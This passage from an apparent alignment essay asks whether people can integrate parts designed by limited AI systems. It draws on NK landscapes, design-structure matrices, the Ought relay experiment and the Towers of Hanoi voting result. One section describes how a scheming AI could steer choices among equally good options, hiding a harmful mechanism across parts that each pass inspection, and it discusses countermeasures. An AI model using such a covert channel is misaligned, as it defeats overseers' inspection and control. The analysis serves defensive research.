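Daniel Levinthal, in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997), used a model of this kind to study how firms change. A firm's attributes affect one another's value, so its landscape has several peaks, and the peak it reaches depends on where it started. Its form at founding therefore has a lasting effect, as a design project's original concept would. One response is to start from several concepts. If one concept in ten leads to a workable machine, 20 independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of including at least one that does. But they could require 20 times as many integration choices,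 unless people can recognize the hopeless attempts early.

Accepting some bad steps can also help. In simulated evolution on NK landscapes, *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes* reports that populations visit the highest peaks at fairly high mutation rates, close to the point where they can no longer stay on a peak. At still higher rates, they stop responding to peaks. Randomness can therefore replace some foresight, but a population makes an enormous number of trials that each take little effort, and engineers can't run nearly as many.

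The NK model at full coupling describes most machines badly. A slightly thicker beam is usually slightly stronger than the old one, but in the model its score is unrelated to the old one's. There is also an argument from evolutionary biology that when designs can vary in many ways, ridges of equally good designs may connect what look like separate peaks, though biologists dispute how far this applies to real organisms. An engineering team could move along such a ridge by accepting changes that make the machine neither better nor worse. So the formula 2^N/(N + 1) is best read as the extreme case, and real designs lie somewhere between it and the single peak at K = 0.

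Removing the traps doesn't guarantee a quick search. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev showed that step-by-step improvement can take exponentially long even on some landscapes with no two-part traps. Each of these landscapes has a single peak, which can be reached from any design in at most N changes, each improving the score. But several improvements are often available at once, and the search has no way to tell which ones are on the short route. If it takes whichever improvement looks best, it may switch the same parts back and forth an enormous number of times. If the number of steps doubles with each added part, it passes a billion at 30 parts, and nearly all of those steps are rework.

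Kaznatcheev's worst-case result shows that such landscapes exist, but it doesn't establish whether machine design is one of them. Engineers also don't need the best design or even a local optimum, only a machine that works well enough. Human-led joining therefore depends on whether the search usually gets stuck before it reaches such a machine, and nobody knows whether it would for a pivotal one. If Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal task is far beyond what people can do now, it probably requires a better design than the search can easily reach.

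### Subgoals that stay solved

Richard Korf, a computer scientist, identified a condition under which step-by-step work succeeds. In a 1987 article, he called subgoals serializable if they can be achieved in some order without ever undoing one already in place. Suppose a task has 10 subgoals and each requires a search through 1,000 possibilities. If the subgoals are serializable and people know the order, the task takes at most 10,000 trials, compared with up to 10^30 if they have to get all 10 right at once.

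*My decomposition of the alignment problem* similarly notes that when subproblems are fully independent, the possibilities add up instead of multiplying. It also warns that "we don't get to choose the problem factorization", since the problem determines which parts people can vary independently. A manager can assign an aircraft's wings and engine to different teams, but a heavier engine still needs a stronger wing.

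Korf's standard example of failure was Rubik's Cube. The obvious subgoals are to put the small pieces in place one at a time, but every strategy he knew of had to move some finished pieces out of place, at least temporarily, to position the next one. Someone who refused to disturb any finished piece would get stuck. One series of subgoals always works, which is to get one move closer to the solution each time. But the only way Korf knew to calculate how many moves remained from an arbitrary position was exhaustive search. This is an example of the relocated-optimization objection, because the steps are easy only for someone who has already done the whole search.

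People still solve the cube without much foresight by learning fixed sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces, then restore them with one more piece in place. Korf called these sequences macro-operators and showed how a program can search for them. They do for the cube what the motor-and-battery package does for the machine. Discovering a sequence can take a long search, but reusing it on later cubes only requires recognizing when it applies. Engineering has many equivalents, such as standard procedures for matching a pump to a pipe system. These would help in designing a new kind of machine wherever it resembles older ones.

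The harder question is who finds the subgoals. According to *Pattern Databases* (1998), a paper on puzzle-solving programs, choosing suitable subgoals usually takes extensive knowledge of the particular problem. That seems to support the critic, who expects a powerful coordinator to hold this knowledge. But in *Subgoal Strategies for Solving Board Puzzles*, a few simple search strategies, one of which generates subgoals automatically, were enough to solve Rubik's Cube, the 15-puzzle and central solitaire, so finding good subgoals did not require anything like general intelligence. Those puzzles have exact rules, though, and a program can try millions of moves very quickly. The result is therefore encouraging for parts of a design that engineers can simulate accurately, but much less so for the rest.

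### How harmless parts make a harmful machine

The risk discussed so far is that people end up with a machine that doesn't work. They could also end up with one that works but does something terrible, even though every part passed inspection.

This can happen without any ill intent. Suppose an engineer adds a backup battery so that a power cut won't stop the machine. A colleague makes it restart automatically after a fault, which improves reliability. A security reviewer removes the remote link, since an intruder might use it. Anyone checking these sensible choices one at a time would approve them, but together they produce a machine that is very hard to switch off. The problem is the combination, so inspecting each part more carefully would not have revealed it. A design with 10,000 parts requires 10,000 inspections, but it has about 50 million pairs of parts that might interact badly.

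An AI with a hidden goal could produce such combinations on purpose. Suppose that at each step all 8 options pass every test and the people have no reason to prefer one. If they follow the AI's recommendation, the AI has 3 bits of influence per step that no inspection can detect. Over 10,000 steps that adds up to 30,000 bits, enough to encode 3,750 characters of text. The AI could use this freedom to spread a harmful mechanism across hundreds of parts, each with a legitimate purpose. Yudkowsky's doubts about checking, in points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, apply to such a mechanism too.

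The defender can take away much of this influence. If the options look equally good, people can choose among them at random, so that the AI controls which options are offered but not which one is picked. The defender can also show each system only its own brief, because planning a mechanism across hundreds of parts requires predicting the other parts. Some training methods, such as MONA, aim to remove the reward for long-range schemes. None of these measures prevents accidental harm, and showing each system only its own brief may make it more likely, because then only the people joining the parts can notice a bad combination.

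People can reduce both kinds of harm by testing the whole machine as well as its parts. Asking "can we still switch it off?" after every hundred choices takes little effort and would probably have caught the problem with the battery, the restart and the missing link, but someone has to think of the question.

### When tests can replace foresight

Defenders of human-led joining answer most of these difficulties by arguing that people don't need to predict how a choice will turn out if they can test it soon enough to change their minds. In the two-part trap, engineers could run the new motor at the new voltage from a laboratory power supply before anyone had designed the new battery. They would see that the motor is excellent and that only the existing battery is holding it back, so the test would remove the valley between 5 and 9.

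Such a test works because it predicts something about the finished machine. A commenter under Raemon's post noted that people are slow at calculating chess moves ahead and so rely heavily on a learned sense of which positions are good. A strong player can often reject a move at a glance. Experienced engineers have a similar sense for familiar kinds of machine, which lets them skip much of the explicit lookahead.

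But that sense has to come from somewhere. In the comments under *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, one reader suggested that learning could do almost everything that search does. The author replied that learning needs either examples of good actions or an environment like chess, where simulation gives rapid feedback. Bridges and electric motors meet these conditions fairly well, since engineers have many past designs and good models of the physics. A machine that relies on an unfamiliar physical effect meets neither condition, and a pivotal machine might well rely on one. Its designers could learn only as fast as they could build and test physical prototypes.

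Tests can also help by ruling out partial solutions, even when they can't predict which ones will succeed. In 1997 Korf published a program that finds the shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube. It uses tables that give the exact number of moves needed to solve some of the pieces while ignoring the others. If the corner pieces alone need nine more moves, the whole cube needs at least nine, so the program can drop that sequence if fewer than nine moves remain within its current limit. Similarly, engineers can add up the weight of the parts chosen so far and abandon the design if the total already exceeds the limit, without knowing how the rest would turn out.

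Korf conjectured that the average search time falls in proportion to the size of the table. Holte (2014) found that this limits how well such methods scale to larger problems. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, so if the conjecture holds, a table with a billion entries still leaves roughly 43 billion positions to search for each problem. Partial tests of this kind save an enormous amount of work, but the remaining work can still grow faster than anyone's ability to do it.

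A test result must also stay valid as the design progresses. An engine that delivers the required thrust on a test stand may overheat inside the aircraft. If later choices regularly invalidate earlier results, the subgoals aren't serializable, and people have to repeat the tests. Some effects appear only when the complete machine operates in the real world. If the first full trial is also the only one, people can test the machine beforehand only against their own model of what it will encounter.

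## Theory: how coupling between parts multiplies the choices

The earlier figure of 10,000 integration choices does not include rework. A stronger engine needs a heavier mount, and the extra weight may require new brakes. If the parts are weakly coupled, such rework might add a few hundred choices, but if they are strongly coupled, people might never finish.

### Two watchmakers

The best-known reason to expect weak coupling comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. His essay "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), later reprinted in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), tells a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts one of them, the piece he is working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he has to start over. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins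 ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses at most one unfinished subassembly per interruption.

Simon assumed a 1 percent chance of interruption with each part added, and calculated that Hora would make about 4,000 times as many watches as Tempus. Saltzer (1996) explains in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, that this figure was too high by a factor of two. If the chance of interruption is p, finishing a piece with k parts takes an average of ((1/(1 − p))^k − 1)/p steps. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 1,174 steps to assemble the 111 pieces in each watch, and so makes 1,973 times as many watches.

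Hora's advantage depends a lot on how often the telephone rings. At a 0.1 percent chance of interruption, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, who is then only 1.5 times as fast. In a design project, the interruptions are later choices that disrupt unfinished work. Stable subassemblies help a great deal when such interruptions are frequent, as long as each disruption stays inside one subassembly.

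Simon thought it usually would. He argued that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact much more strongly within a subsystem than across subsystems. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of Simon's essay, calls this the essay's most useful idea for organisations. If engineers divide a machine with 10,000 parts into 100 modules of 100 parts, only 495,000 of the about 50 million pairs of parts lie within a module. If parts in different modules affect each other only through a few interfaces, the engineers can ignore nearly all the other pairs.

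However, Simon's argument is about which systems survive. Saltzer stresses that Simon was not advising designers to start with a hierarchy, and notes that several computer systems began without one. Early file systems and network names were flat, and engineers added levels later. A pivotal machine would probably be the first of its kind, and such machines may likewise be more tightly coupled than their successors, because nobody has yet had time to find good boundaries between the parts.

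### Who writes the design rules

Internet names show how a boundary can turn a worldwide requirement into a series of small local choices. Every computer needs a different name, and no central office could check hundreds of millions of them against one another. Under one rule about how names fit together, a central body hands out "edu", whoever runs "edu" hands out "mit", and someone at MIT can name a machine "ginger" after checking only the local list.

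Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry, call such decisions design rules. Their book *Design Rules* (2000) describes how designers settle in advance what the modules are, how they connect and how to test them. Everything else about a module is hidden, meaning that other teams don't need to know it. A team can then redesign its own module as often as it likes without making other teams change theirs.

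Design rules also let people combine the best results from separate attempts. Suppose a machine has ten modules and teams make five versions of each. These 50 versions can form 5^10, or nearly 10 million, different machines. If the rules hold, people can find the best machine with only 50 tests, by picking the best version of each module. Such rules would make human-led joining much easier, and limited AIs could produce the versions.

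The relocated-optimization objection applies again when someone has to write the rules. In the earlier motor and battery example, the old and new versions ran at different voltages. A rule that fixes the new voltage removes the trap, since either team can then replace its part without waiting for the other. But if the rule fixes the old voltage, the machine stays at the lower score however well both teams work. So the person who writes the rule needs to know something about machines that nobody has built yet. Saltzer similarly warns that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible but are wrong.

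This difficulty is serious, but smaller than the one the original objection raises. Whoever sets the voltage has to know which voltage allows both a good motor and a good battery, but doesn't need to design either. People can sometimes learn this from existing machines or a rough prototype. They could also try several sets of rules, although a bad set may look good until most of the modules are finished.

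### Measuring how work creates more work

Engineers use a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each task, to see where rework will arise. The marks in a task's row show which other tasks it needs information from, and the marks in its column show which tasks use its results. If engineers can reorder the table so that every mark lies below the diagonal, they can do each task after the ones it depends on, without guessing at the information it needs.

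Design tasks usually can't all be done in sequence. *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1995) gives the example of a simplified camera with eight design tasks. The specifications and general concept come first, and the lens optics come before the lens housing. But the shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism depend on one another in a loop, so their designers have to start with assumptions and redo part of the work when those turn out to be wrong.

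Smith and Eppinger's work transformation matrix replaces the marks with numbers that measure this rework. Here is an invented version for a machine with three tasks:

| | After a full motor design | After a full battery design | After a full frame design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of motor design to redo | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of battery design to redo | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Share of frame design to redo | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

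Suppose three teams work in parallel and complete three designs in the first round. The results then force them to redo 0.4 of the motor (0.3 because of the battery and 0.1 because of the frame), 0.6 of the battery and 0.5 of the frame. That is 1.5 designs' worth of work, and it causes another 0.75 in the next round. By the time the process settles, they have done six designs' worth of work to get three. The battery team has done the most, about 2.16 times its original task.

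The total halves in each round because every column adds up to 0.5. If every number in the motor table were twice as large, each round would create as much work as it finished, and the teams would go on forever. When the columns differ, each round eventually multiplies the remaining work by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from its entries. The remaining work shrinks toward zero if this eigenvalue is below 1. Smith and Eppinger's illustrative numbers for the four coupled camera tasks give an eigenvalue of 0.674, and the teams do about 12.5 tasks' worth of work instead of 4.

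The same reasoning gives a simple formula for integration choices. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the average number of other choices that people must reopen each time they settle one. After settling N choices, they have ρN to make again. Settling those reopens ρ²N, and so on. The total is

N + ρN + ρ²N + … = N/(1 − ρ), provided that ρ is less than 1.

| ρ | Total for 10,000 original choices | Rounds until fewer than one choice remains open |
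|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 917 |
| 1 or more | No limit | Never |

The right-hand column assumes that people settle all open choices in parallel and then find out which ones they must reopen. Rework therefore adds to serial depth as well as to the number of choices. The total is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is high. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.15 adds about 650 choices, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 100,000. Anyone planning a tightly coupled project would need a fairly precise value of ρ to estimate the work even roughly.

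### Why an average can mislead

The formula treats all choices as equally coupled. Suppose instead that 9,900 of the 10,000 choices never reopen anything, while each of the remaining 100 reopens an average of 1.1 others within that group. The average ρ for the whole machine is only 0.011, so the formula gives about 10,111 choices. In fact the group of 100 never settles. Detecting this requires the largest eigenvalue, here 1.1, instead of the average.

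Coupling in real machines is uneven. Smith and Eppinger applied their method to brake design at General Motors, where a matrix of more than 100 design parameters had a tightly coupled core of 28. They asked the engineers how strongly each parameter depended on the others and scored the answers as 0.5 for strong, 0.25 for medium and 0.05 for weak. The eigenvectors of the matrix indicate which tasks people will rework most, and *Advanced Numerical DSM techniques* recommends them to managers for finding these tasks.

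The engineers had believed that noise, pulsation and wear controlled how often they went back to redesign the brakes. In the model, the group of parameters that took longest to settle mainly concerned stopping distance, especially the car's deceleration and the force a driver must apply to the pedal. The engineers were experienced and the product was mature, yet Smith and Eppinger report that they generally didn't understand the interactions between parameters well and needed slow, costly experiments to resolve them. The model's numbers are rough estimates, so it may have picked out the wrong group. But a team designing an unfamiliar machine would have even less reason to trust its first guess about where rework comes from.

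The model also assumes that the teams know all the tasks and that the dependencies stay the same throughout the project. Smith and Eppinger think this is reasonable for brakes but less so for new or rapidly changing technology. Another simplification is that each unit of work creates a fixed amount of rework. They find this hard to defend from evidence, though they note that real designs tend to converge. Engineers learn as they go, and late changes are often smaller than early ones. For a pivotal machine, nobody knows ρ, so the model can only give results for an assumed value.

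Step-by-step work can't succeed if each correction causes an average of one further problem, even if every correction solves the problem it addresses. Some machines may be close to this limit. In a pulsed laser, for example, changing the pump power affects how hot the crystal gets, which distorts the beam. Correcting the beam can then alter the pulse length or damage the crystal.

Coupling can also slow improvement even when people never get stuck. In 2011 James McNerney and three colleagues published a model of how the cost of a technology falls. Each attempt to improve a component randomly changes its cost and the costs of the components tied to it, and the designers keep the change only if the total cost falls. As the design gets better, a random change becomes less likely to help, and especially unlikely to help several components at once. In the simplest version, where each attempt changes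 d components, halving the cost requires multiplying the total number of attempts by 2^d, which is 2 if d is 1 and 1,024 if d is 10. Engineers don't make changes at random, so they should do better than this, but they would still find each improvement harder to get if they had to make ten components fit together every time.

### Why large projects are worse

Size alone can push ρ above 1. Suppose that settling any choice has a 1 in 20,000 chance of reopening any other given choice. With 10,000 choices, ρ is about 0.5, and people must make about 20,000 choices in total, counting reopened ones. With 20,000 choices, ρ is about 1, and the total has no limit. Breaking each hard choice into five easier ones could have the same effect. The original 10,000 choices would become 50,000, and ρ would be 2.5 if the chance stayed the same. The chance would probably fall, since smaller choices should affect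 fewer things, but it would have to fall below 1 in 50,000 before the work could converge. Near-decomposability matters so much for the reply because, if choices mostly affect others in the same module, people can add more modules without raising ρ much.

It is less clear whether better communication can do the same. In *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003) ask whether frequent and rich communication can control the difficulty of coordinating large projects, or whether that difficulty is inevitable. They refer to the idea that a project forms the kind of rugged landscape described earlier. In a companion paper, *Concurrent Engineering and Design Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects* (2003), Loch, Mihm and Huchzermeier point out that doing more activities in parallel makes coordination harder because more of them interact.

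Parallel work can make a design oscillate. For example, ten teams are designing a machine that is 10 kilograms too heavy. Each team removes a quarter of the excess, or 2.5 kilograms, from its own part. Together they remove 25 kilograms, which leaves the machine 15 kilograms too light. If each team then adds a quarter of that 15 kilograms to its part, the next version is 22.5 kilograms too heavy. The design gets worse each round, even though every team responds sensibly to accurate information. With four teams, the same rule would have removed exactly the 10 extra kilograms in the first round.

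Faster communication would help if the teams acted one at a time, since each could see what the last had done, but the work would then take more steps in sequence. Alternatively, a coordinator could solve the problem in one round by telling each of the ten teams to remove one kilogram. That takes very little intelligence if a kilogram is equally easy to remove anywhere. If removing it does no harm to the frame but ruins the motor, the coordinator needs to know more about both.

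### When a small problem needs the whole picture

Design rules depend on abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that let one team use another's part without understanding how it works inside. An abstraction is leaky if those internal details still matter outside the part. For example, a battery rated at 48 volts may deliver only 41 on a cold morning, and a motor team that knows only the rating won't expect the drop.

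An engineer who has worked on many small design teams argues that all abstractions are leaky, and that this limits how far people can divide a task. He agrees that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could. In his experience, though, they must constantly explain things to one another, until their knowledge of the task overlaps heavily. He thinks the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth as much time, because nobody would understand the task well enough to notice that someone had split it badly.

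His reason is that the best solution to a problem often lies in another part of the design. At his last job, the best way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. A problem with an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, might disappear once someone realized that the users didn't need quite what the team had assumed. So he checked laser and chip specifications and sketched algorithms, even though he wasn't the best person on the team at any of these jobs.

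This is one person's experience, and people divide many tasks successfully, as they do on production lines and in competitive markets. But a few problems that resist division are enough for the method to fail on a pivotal design, because one unworkable component can ruin the machine. The argument also weakens some versions of human-led joining more than others. A core of ten engineers who know the whole design could direct thousands of narrow AI systems and look for solutions that cross module boundaries. A hundred supervisors who each understand one module would miss those solutions. The core team is hard to enlarge because each member must know the whole design, so human throughput may be much lower than the number of available engineers suggests.

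AI could make it easier to share knowledge. In the same debate, an AI researcher pointed out that developers can work out an elaborate way of coordinating once and then use it with every copy of a model, whereas each new human employee has to learn it. Copies could also read every specification in the project, but that would remove the earlier safeguard of showing each system only its own brief.

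### Lowering ρ

Smith and Eppinger distinguish two ways to speed up a coupled project: finishing each round faster and needing fewer rounds. Lowering ρ reduces the number of rounds. The methods for lowering it require quite different work from the coordinator.

The least demanding option is to do the tasks in a better order. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, use the matrix to look for better sequences and ways of defining the tasks. If the voltage affects 500 choices and the colour of the casing affects none, people should settle the voltage first. A coordinator needs to know which choices depend on the voltage, not which voltage is best, and that is much less than step 5 of the objection supposes. Still, a full matrix for 10,000 choices has about 100 million cells. Most would be empty, and a weak planner could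 suggest which ones to fill, but Smith and Eppinger spent several months on field work at General Motors for a core of 28 parameters.

Engineers can also leave margins. If the battery can supply 20 percent more current than the motor needs, a slightly larger motor doesn't reopen the design of the battery. Suppose that margins throughout a machine prevent half of all reopened choices. If ρ was 0.9, it falls to 0.45, and the total for 10,000 original choices drops from 100,000 to about 18,000. Adding margins takes no great insight, but it makes the machine heavier and less efficient, and a machine at the limit of what is physically possible may have no room for them. Narrow interfaces in general also reduce efficiency. In *How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online discussion of how to divide engineering work, one participant argues that they allow more parallel work but make the result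 much less efficient. Another replies that anyone directing more than ten people has to split the work somehow, and mentions that SpaceX initially divided its engineering work into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch.

Good simulations let one team predict what another will need, so fewer assumptions turn out to be wrong. The coordinator then needs a model that people can trust. Brake engineers had decades of experience but still lacked such a model for many of the interactions. AI could help build better models, but people would have to check them against physical tests before relying on them.

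Smith and Eppinger also say that a project that doesn't converge may have specifications that no design can meet, or designers who refuse to compromise. Relaxing a requirement can end a loop at once, but the coordinator must then know which requirements the machine can do without. For a pivotal machine, relaxing the wrong one could mean that the acute risk period continues.

Finally, a project can give all the tightly coupled tasks to one designer, who resolves the conflicts without passing work back and forth. This makes the coordinator's job easier by moving the difficult work to the designer. One team of engineers can probably handle 28 brake parameters. But if a pivotal machine has a coupled core of 5,000 parameters, the only designer that could handle them all at once might be the kind of AI that people divided the task to avoid using.

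## Experiments on tasks split among workers who see only a part

Researchers can't measure coupling in a pivotal machine that doesn't exist yet, but they can divide smaller tasks and see what goes wrong. The workers were people in some experiments and language models in others, and each saw only part of the task or worked on it only briefly. The tasks were puzzles, book summaries and office work rather than machine design, but the experiments still help show whether it is harder to split a task or to join the results.

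### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran the best-known experiment with people. Its main software arranged work as a tree of questions and answers, like HCH, but for this project Ought wanted to explore how people would divide a task if the software didn't impose a tree (*Progress update*, 2018). The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher.

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the game. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen neither the problem nor the earlier work,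 took over for ten minutes. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The 103 volunteers solved only four of the 40 problems they started, but they spread their effort thinly. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about 288 turns, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Many problems therefore received less labour than one person would have needed to solve them. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work. They made no rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve with practice.

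The individual chains give a better idea of what went wrong. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, 13 attempts brought the answer to within about 0.00000001 of the correct value, which still counted as unsolved. The 41 players in the longest chain worked for almost seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the end because the program was too large and complex for anyone to find the error in ten minutes. Everyone could see that the final answer was wrong, but they couldn't tell from that which earlier contributions to reject.

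One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. This player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full problem. So players could do the pieces once someone had defined them clearly. The difficulty was that every player also had to act as coordinator, working out what previous players had done and choosing the next piece within the same ten minutes.

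This overhead depends heavily on the length of the turn. If reading the notes takes seven minutes, a player with ten minutes has three left for new work, while a player with an hour has 53. Engineers who stay on a project for months would lose far less time to reading notes, but they would face a similar overhead whenever they returned to a part of the design they hadn't looked at for weeks.

Better notes might have helped. Players began to label their notes so that others could see what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up and writing down next steps. A reader of the write-up suggested assigning a player to do only that at regular intervals. But in a related experiment, where people tried to improve a tool and could pass on only limited information, passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that the theory made people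 stop experimenting too early.

Goldhaber later said that the relay hadn't been particularly informative about the general question. The players found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### The dispute over the relay

Wentworth drew a much stronger conclusion, that people had "utterly failed to factor the problems well", just as he would expect from watching real companies. He relied on a participant's account that the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one in most cases, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought turns lasted about five minutes but wasn't sure; Ought's figure is ten. He wrote this in a deliberately one-sided rant and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder.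 Ought's account supports his complaint about catching up on earlier work, but not the suggestion that progress never accumulated, since it did on Prize Strings.

Wentworth's comparison with companies is closer to human-led joining than the relay is. A business owner knows what a contract is for, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects the two to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert on contracts. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could also program did much better than a designer working with an engineer. People joining AI-made parts would be like the ordinary business owner. They would know what the machine is for, while the systems proposing the parts might know much more about the parts.

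Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He expected the relay to be more than 50 times slower on one puzzle that might take a person five hours, requiring over 250 hours of work and 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was far more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the first four and find the answer alone. He would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes. Because he had expected the result, it gave him little reason to change his mind about AI workers.

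Shah saw several differences between those workers and the people in existing organisations. Typical employees don't fully share their organisation's goals, whereas he hoped to train AI workers that simply try to do the task. Developers can also teach every copy of a model the same elaborate protocol, and he suspected that the relay players would have done much better if they had agreed on one in advance. Repeated amplification could also imitate an organisation far larger than any human one. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds correspond to about 2^100 workers.

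Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that protocols should then be central to the proposals and that testing them on people should be a high priority. He was unimpressed by the argument from size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Size would help human-led joining even less, because a project can copy the weak AIs that make the parts but not the engineers who decide whether the parts fit.

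Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, argued that economists' explanations of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient depend on people wanting different things. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of those inefficiencies should disappear from the models. He asked why a system of copies with one goal and practically unlimited free labour should fail as real organisations do. Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH, but thought that Wentworth hadn't explained why it would fail in this way.

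Wentworth answered that people with shared goals still lack information about each other's work. He had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people, where hardly anyone was trying to take undue credit. The relay supports him to some extent, because the volunteers all wanted the same answer and had little reason to mislead one another, but still had trouble finding out what the others had done.

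Another participant in the debate gave an example of an easy way to share such information. Early in the pandemic, the people in his shared house spent hours each week negotiating rules about what everyone could do. They then replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The residents trusted each other to report honestly, so the charge wasn't needed to stop cheating. It let each of them weigh an activity against the risk to the others without another meeting.

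Engineers could use a price in the same way to join parts. In the earlier example of ten teams and an overweight machine, the coordinator needed to know which parts could lose weight without harm. If the coordinator instead charges every team for each kilogram and raises the charge until the total weight is low enough, the frame team will remove weight where that is easy and the motor team will keep what it needs. The coordinator doesn't have to understand either part. This works for quantities that can be added up across parts, such as weight, power or cost. It won't reveal that a new motor needs a new battery, or that three features, each harmless alone, together make the machine impossible to switch off.

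Wentworth also worried that in a very large tree, some workers would produce claims that are more persuasive than true, and that each level of coordinators would tend to pass the most persuasive ones upwards when joining answers. He thought this could happen even if everyone meant well. He would be a lot more optimistic if the workers could run experiments. This favours machine design, where people can often measure a part's performance instead of relying on an argument about it.

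### Tasks that come with a division

Wentworth complained that some of the more successful experiments had used tasks that are easy to divide, and that the researchers had written in the division themselves. Recursive book summarisation is an early example. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The method cuts a book into passages, summarises each one, joins the summaries into a shorter text, and repeats this on the new text until only one summary is left. People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing its attempts. They could do this for a passage or a group of summaries without reading the whole book, so each judgement was small enough for one person to make.

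The model produced sensible summaries of books, but on average they were clearly worse than summaries by people who had read the book. About 5 percent matched the human summaries in quality, and many read like a list of events. Wu and colleagues also found errors caused by dividing the task. In *Pride and Prejudice*, one character asks for another's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Similarly, a worker summarising the third chapter of a mystery novel can't know that a detail will matter in the thirtieth.

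A program could split a book by counting words. Joining the summaries was the hard part, and much of the damage happened before it began. If the first summary leaves out the detail that identifies the murderer, no coordinator higher up can restore it without returning to the text. An engineer who receives only a summary of each component has the same problem. The project needs a way for people to ask about details that seemed unimportant when the designers summarized the component.

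In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that language models had completed a much longer task without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each worker, a separate call to a small language model, made one move. It received the current position, the previous move and a rule. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, the worker had to move that disc one peg in a fixed direction. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disc. The worker then wrote down the new position for the next worker.

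A single worker was reliable on each move, but not reliable enough for a million of them. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked the same question several times and took the first answer to get a certain number of votes ahead of every other answer. They also threw out answers that were far too long or in the wrong format, since these often meant that the model had become confused. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the rest, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability

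1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose that p is 99.8 percent. The effect of waiting for a larger lead is then dramatic:

| Lead required | Average number of mistakes in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 vote | about 2,100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 4 | 1.5 percent |
| 3 votes | about 0.008 | 99 percent |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average. The lead needed for a reliable run grows very slowly with the number of moves.

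Voting would help with the earlier example of 10,000 integration choices, where people who judge 99 percent of them correctly make about 100 mistakes. If several people judged each choice independently until one option led by three votes, they would have a 99 percent chance of making no mistakes. This would take about 30,600 judgements instead of 10,000. But the calculation fails if the mistakes have a common cause. If 100 of the choices involve an effect that engineers' training doesn't cover, most of them will vote for the wrong option every time. Even when 40 percent of voters are right, waiting for a lead of three picks the right answer only 23 percent of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

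Neither splitting nor joining was hard in the Hanoi run, because the rule already solves the puzzle and the whole state of the work fits into a short description of three pegs. Meyerson and colleagues were testing whether models could carry out a known plan, so they supplied the plan themselves. The result is therefore no evidence that weak workers can find the steps, but it is strong evidence that a very long chain of small steps need not fail from accumulated errors, which a defender of decomposition needs to show.

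The run also depended on machine speed, because each of its 1,048,575 moves had to wait for the one before. People approving one move a minute for eight hours a day would have needed almost 2,200 working days.

### Which tasks gain from several agents

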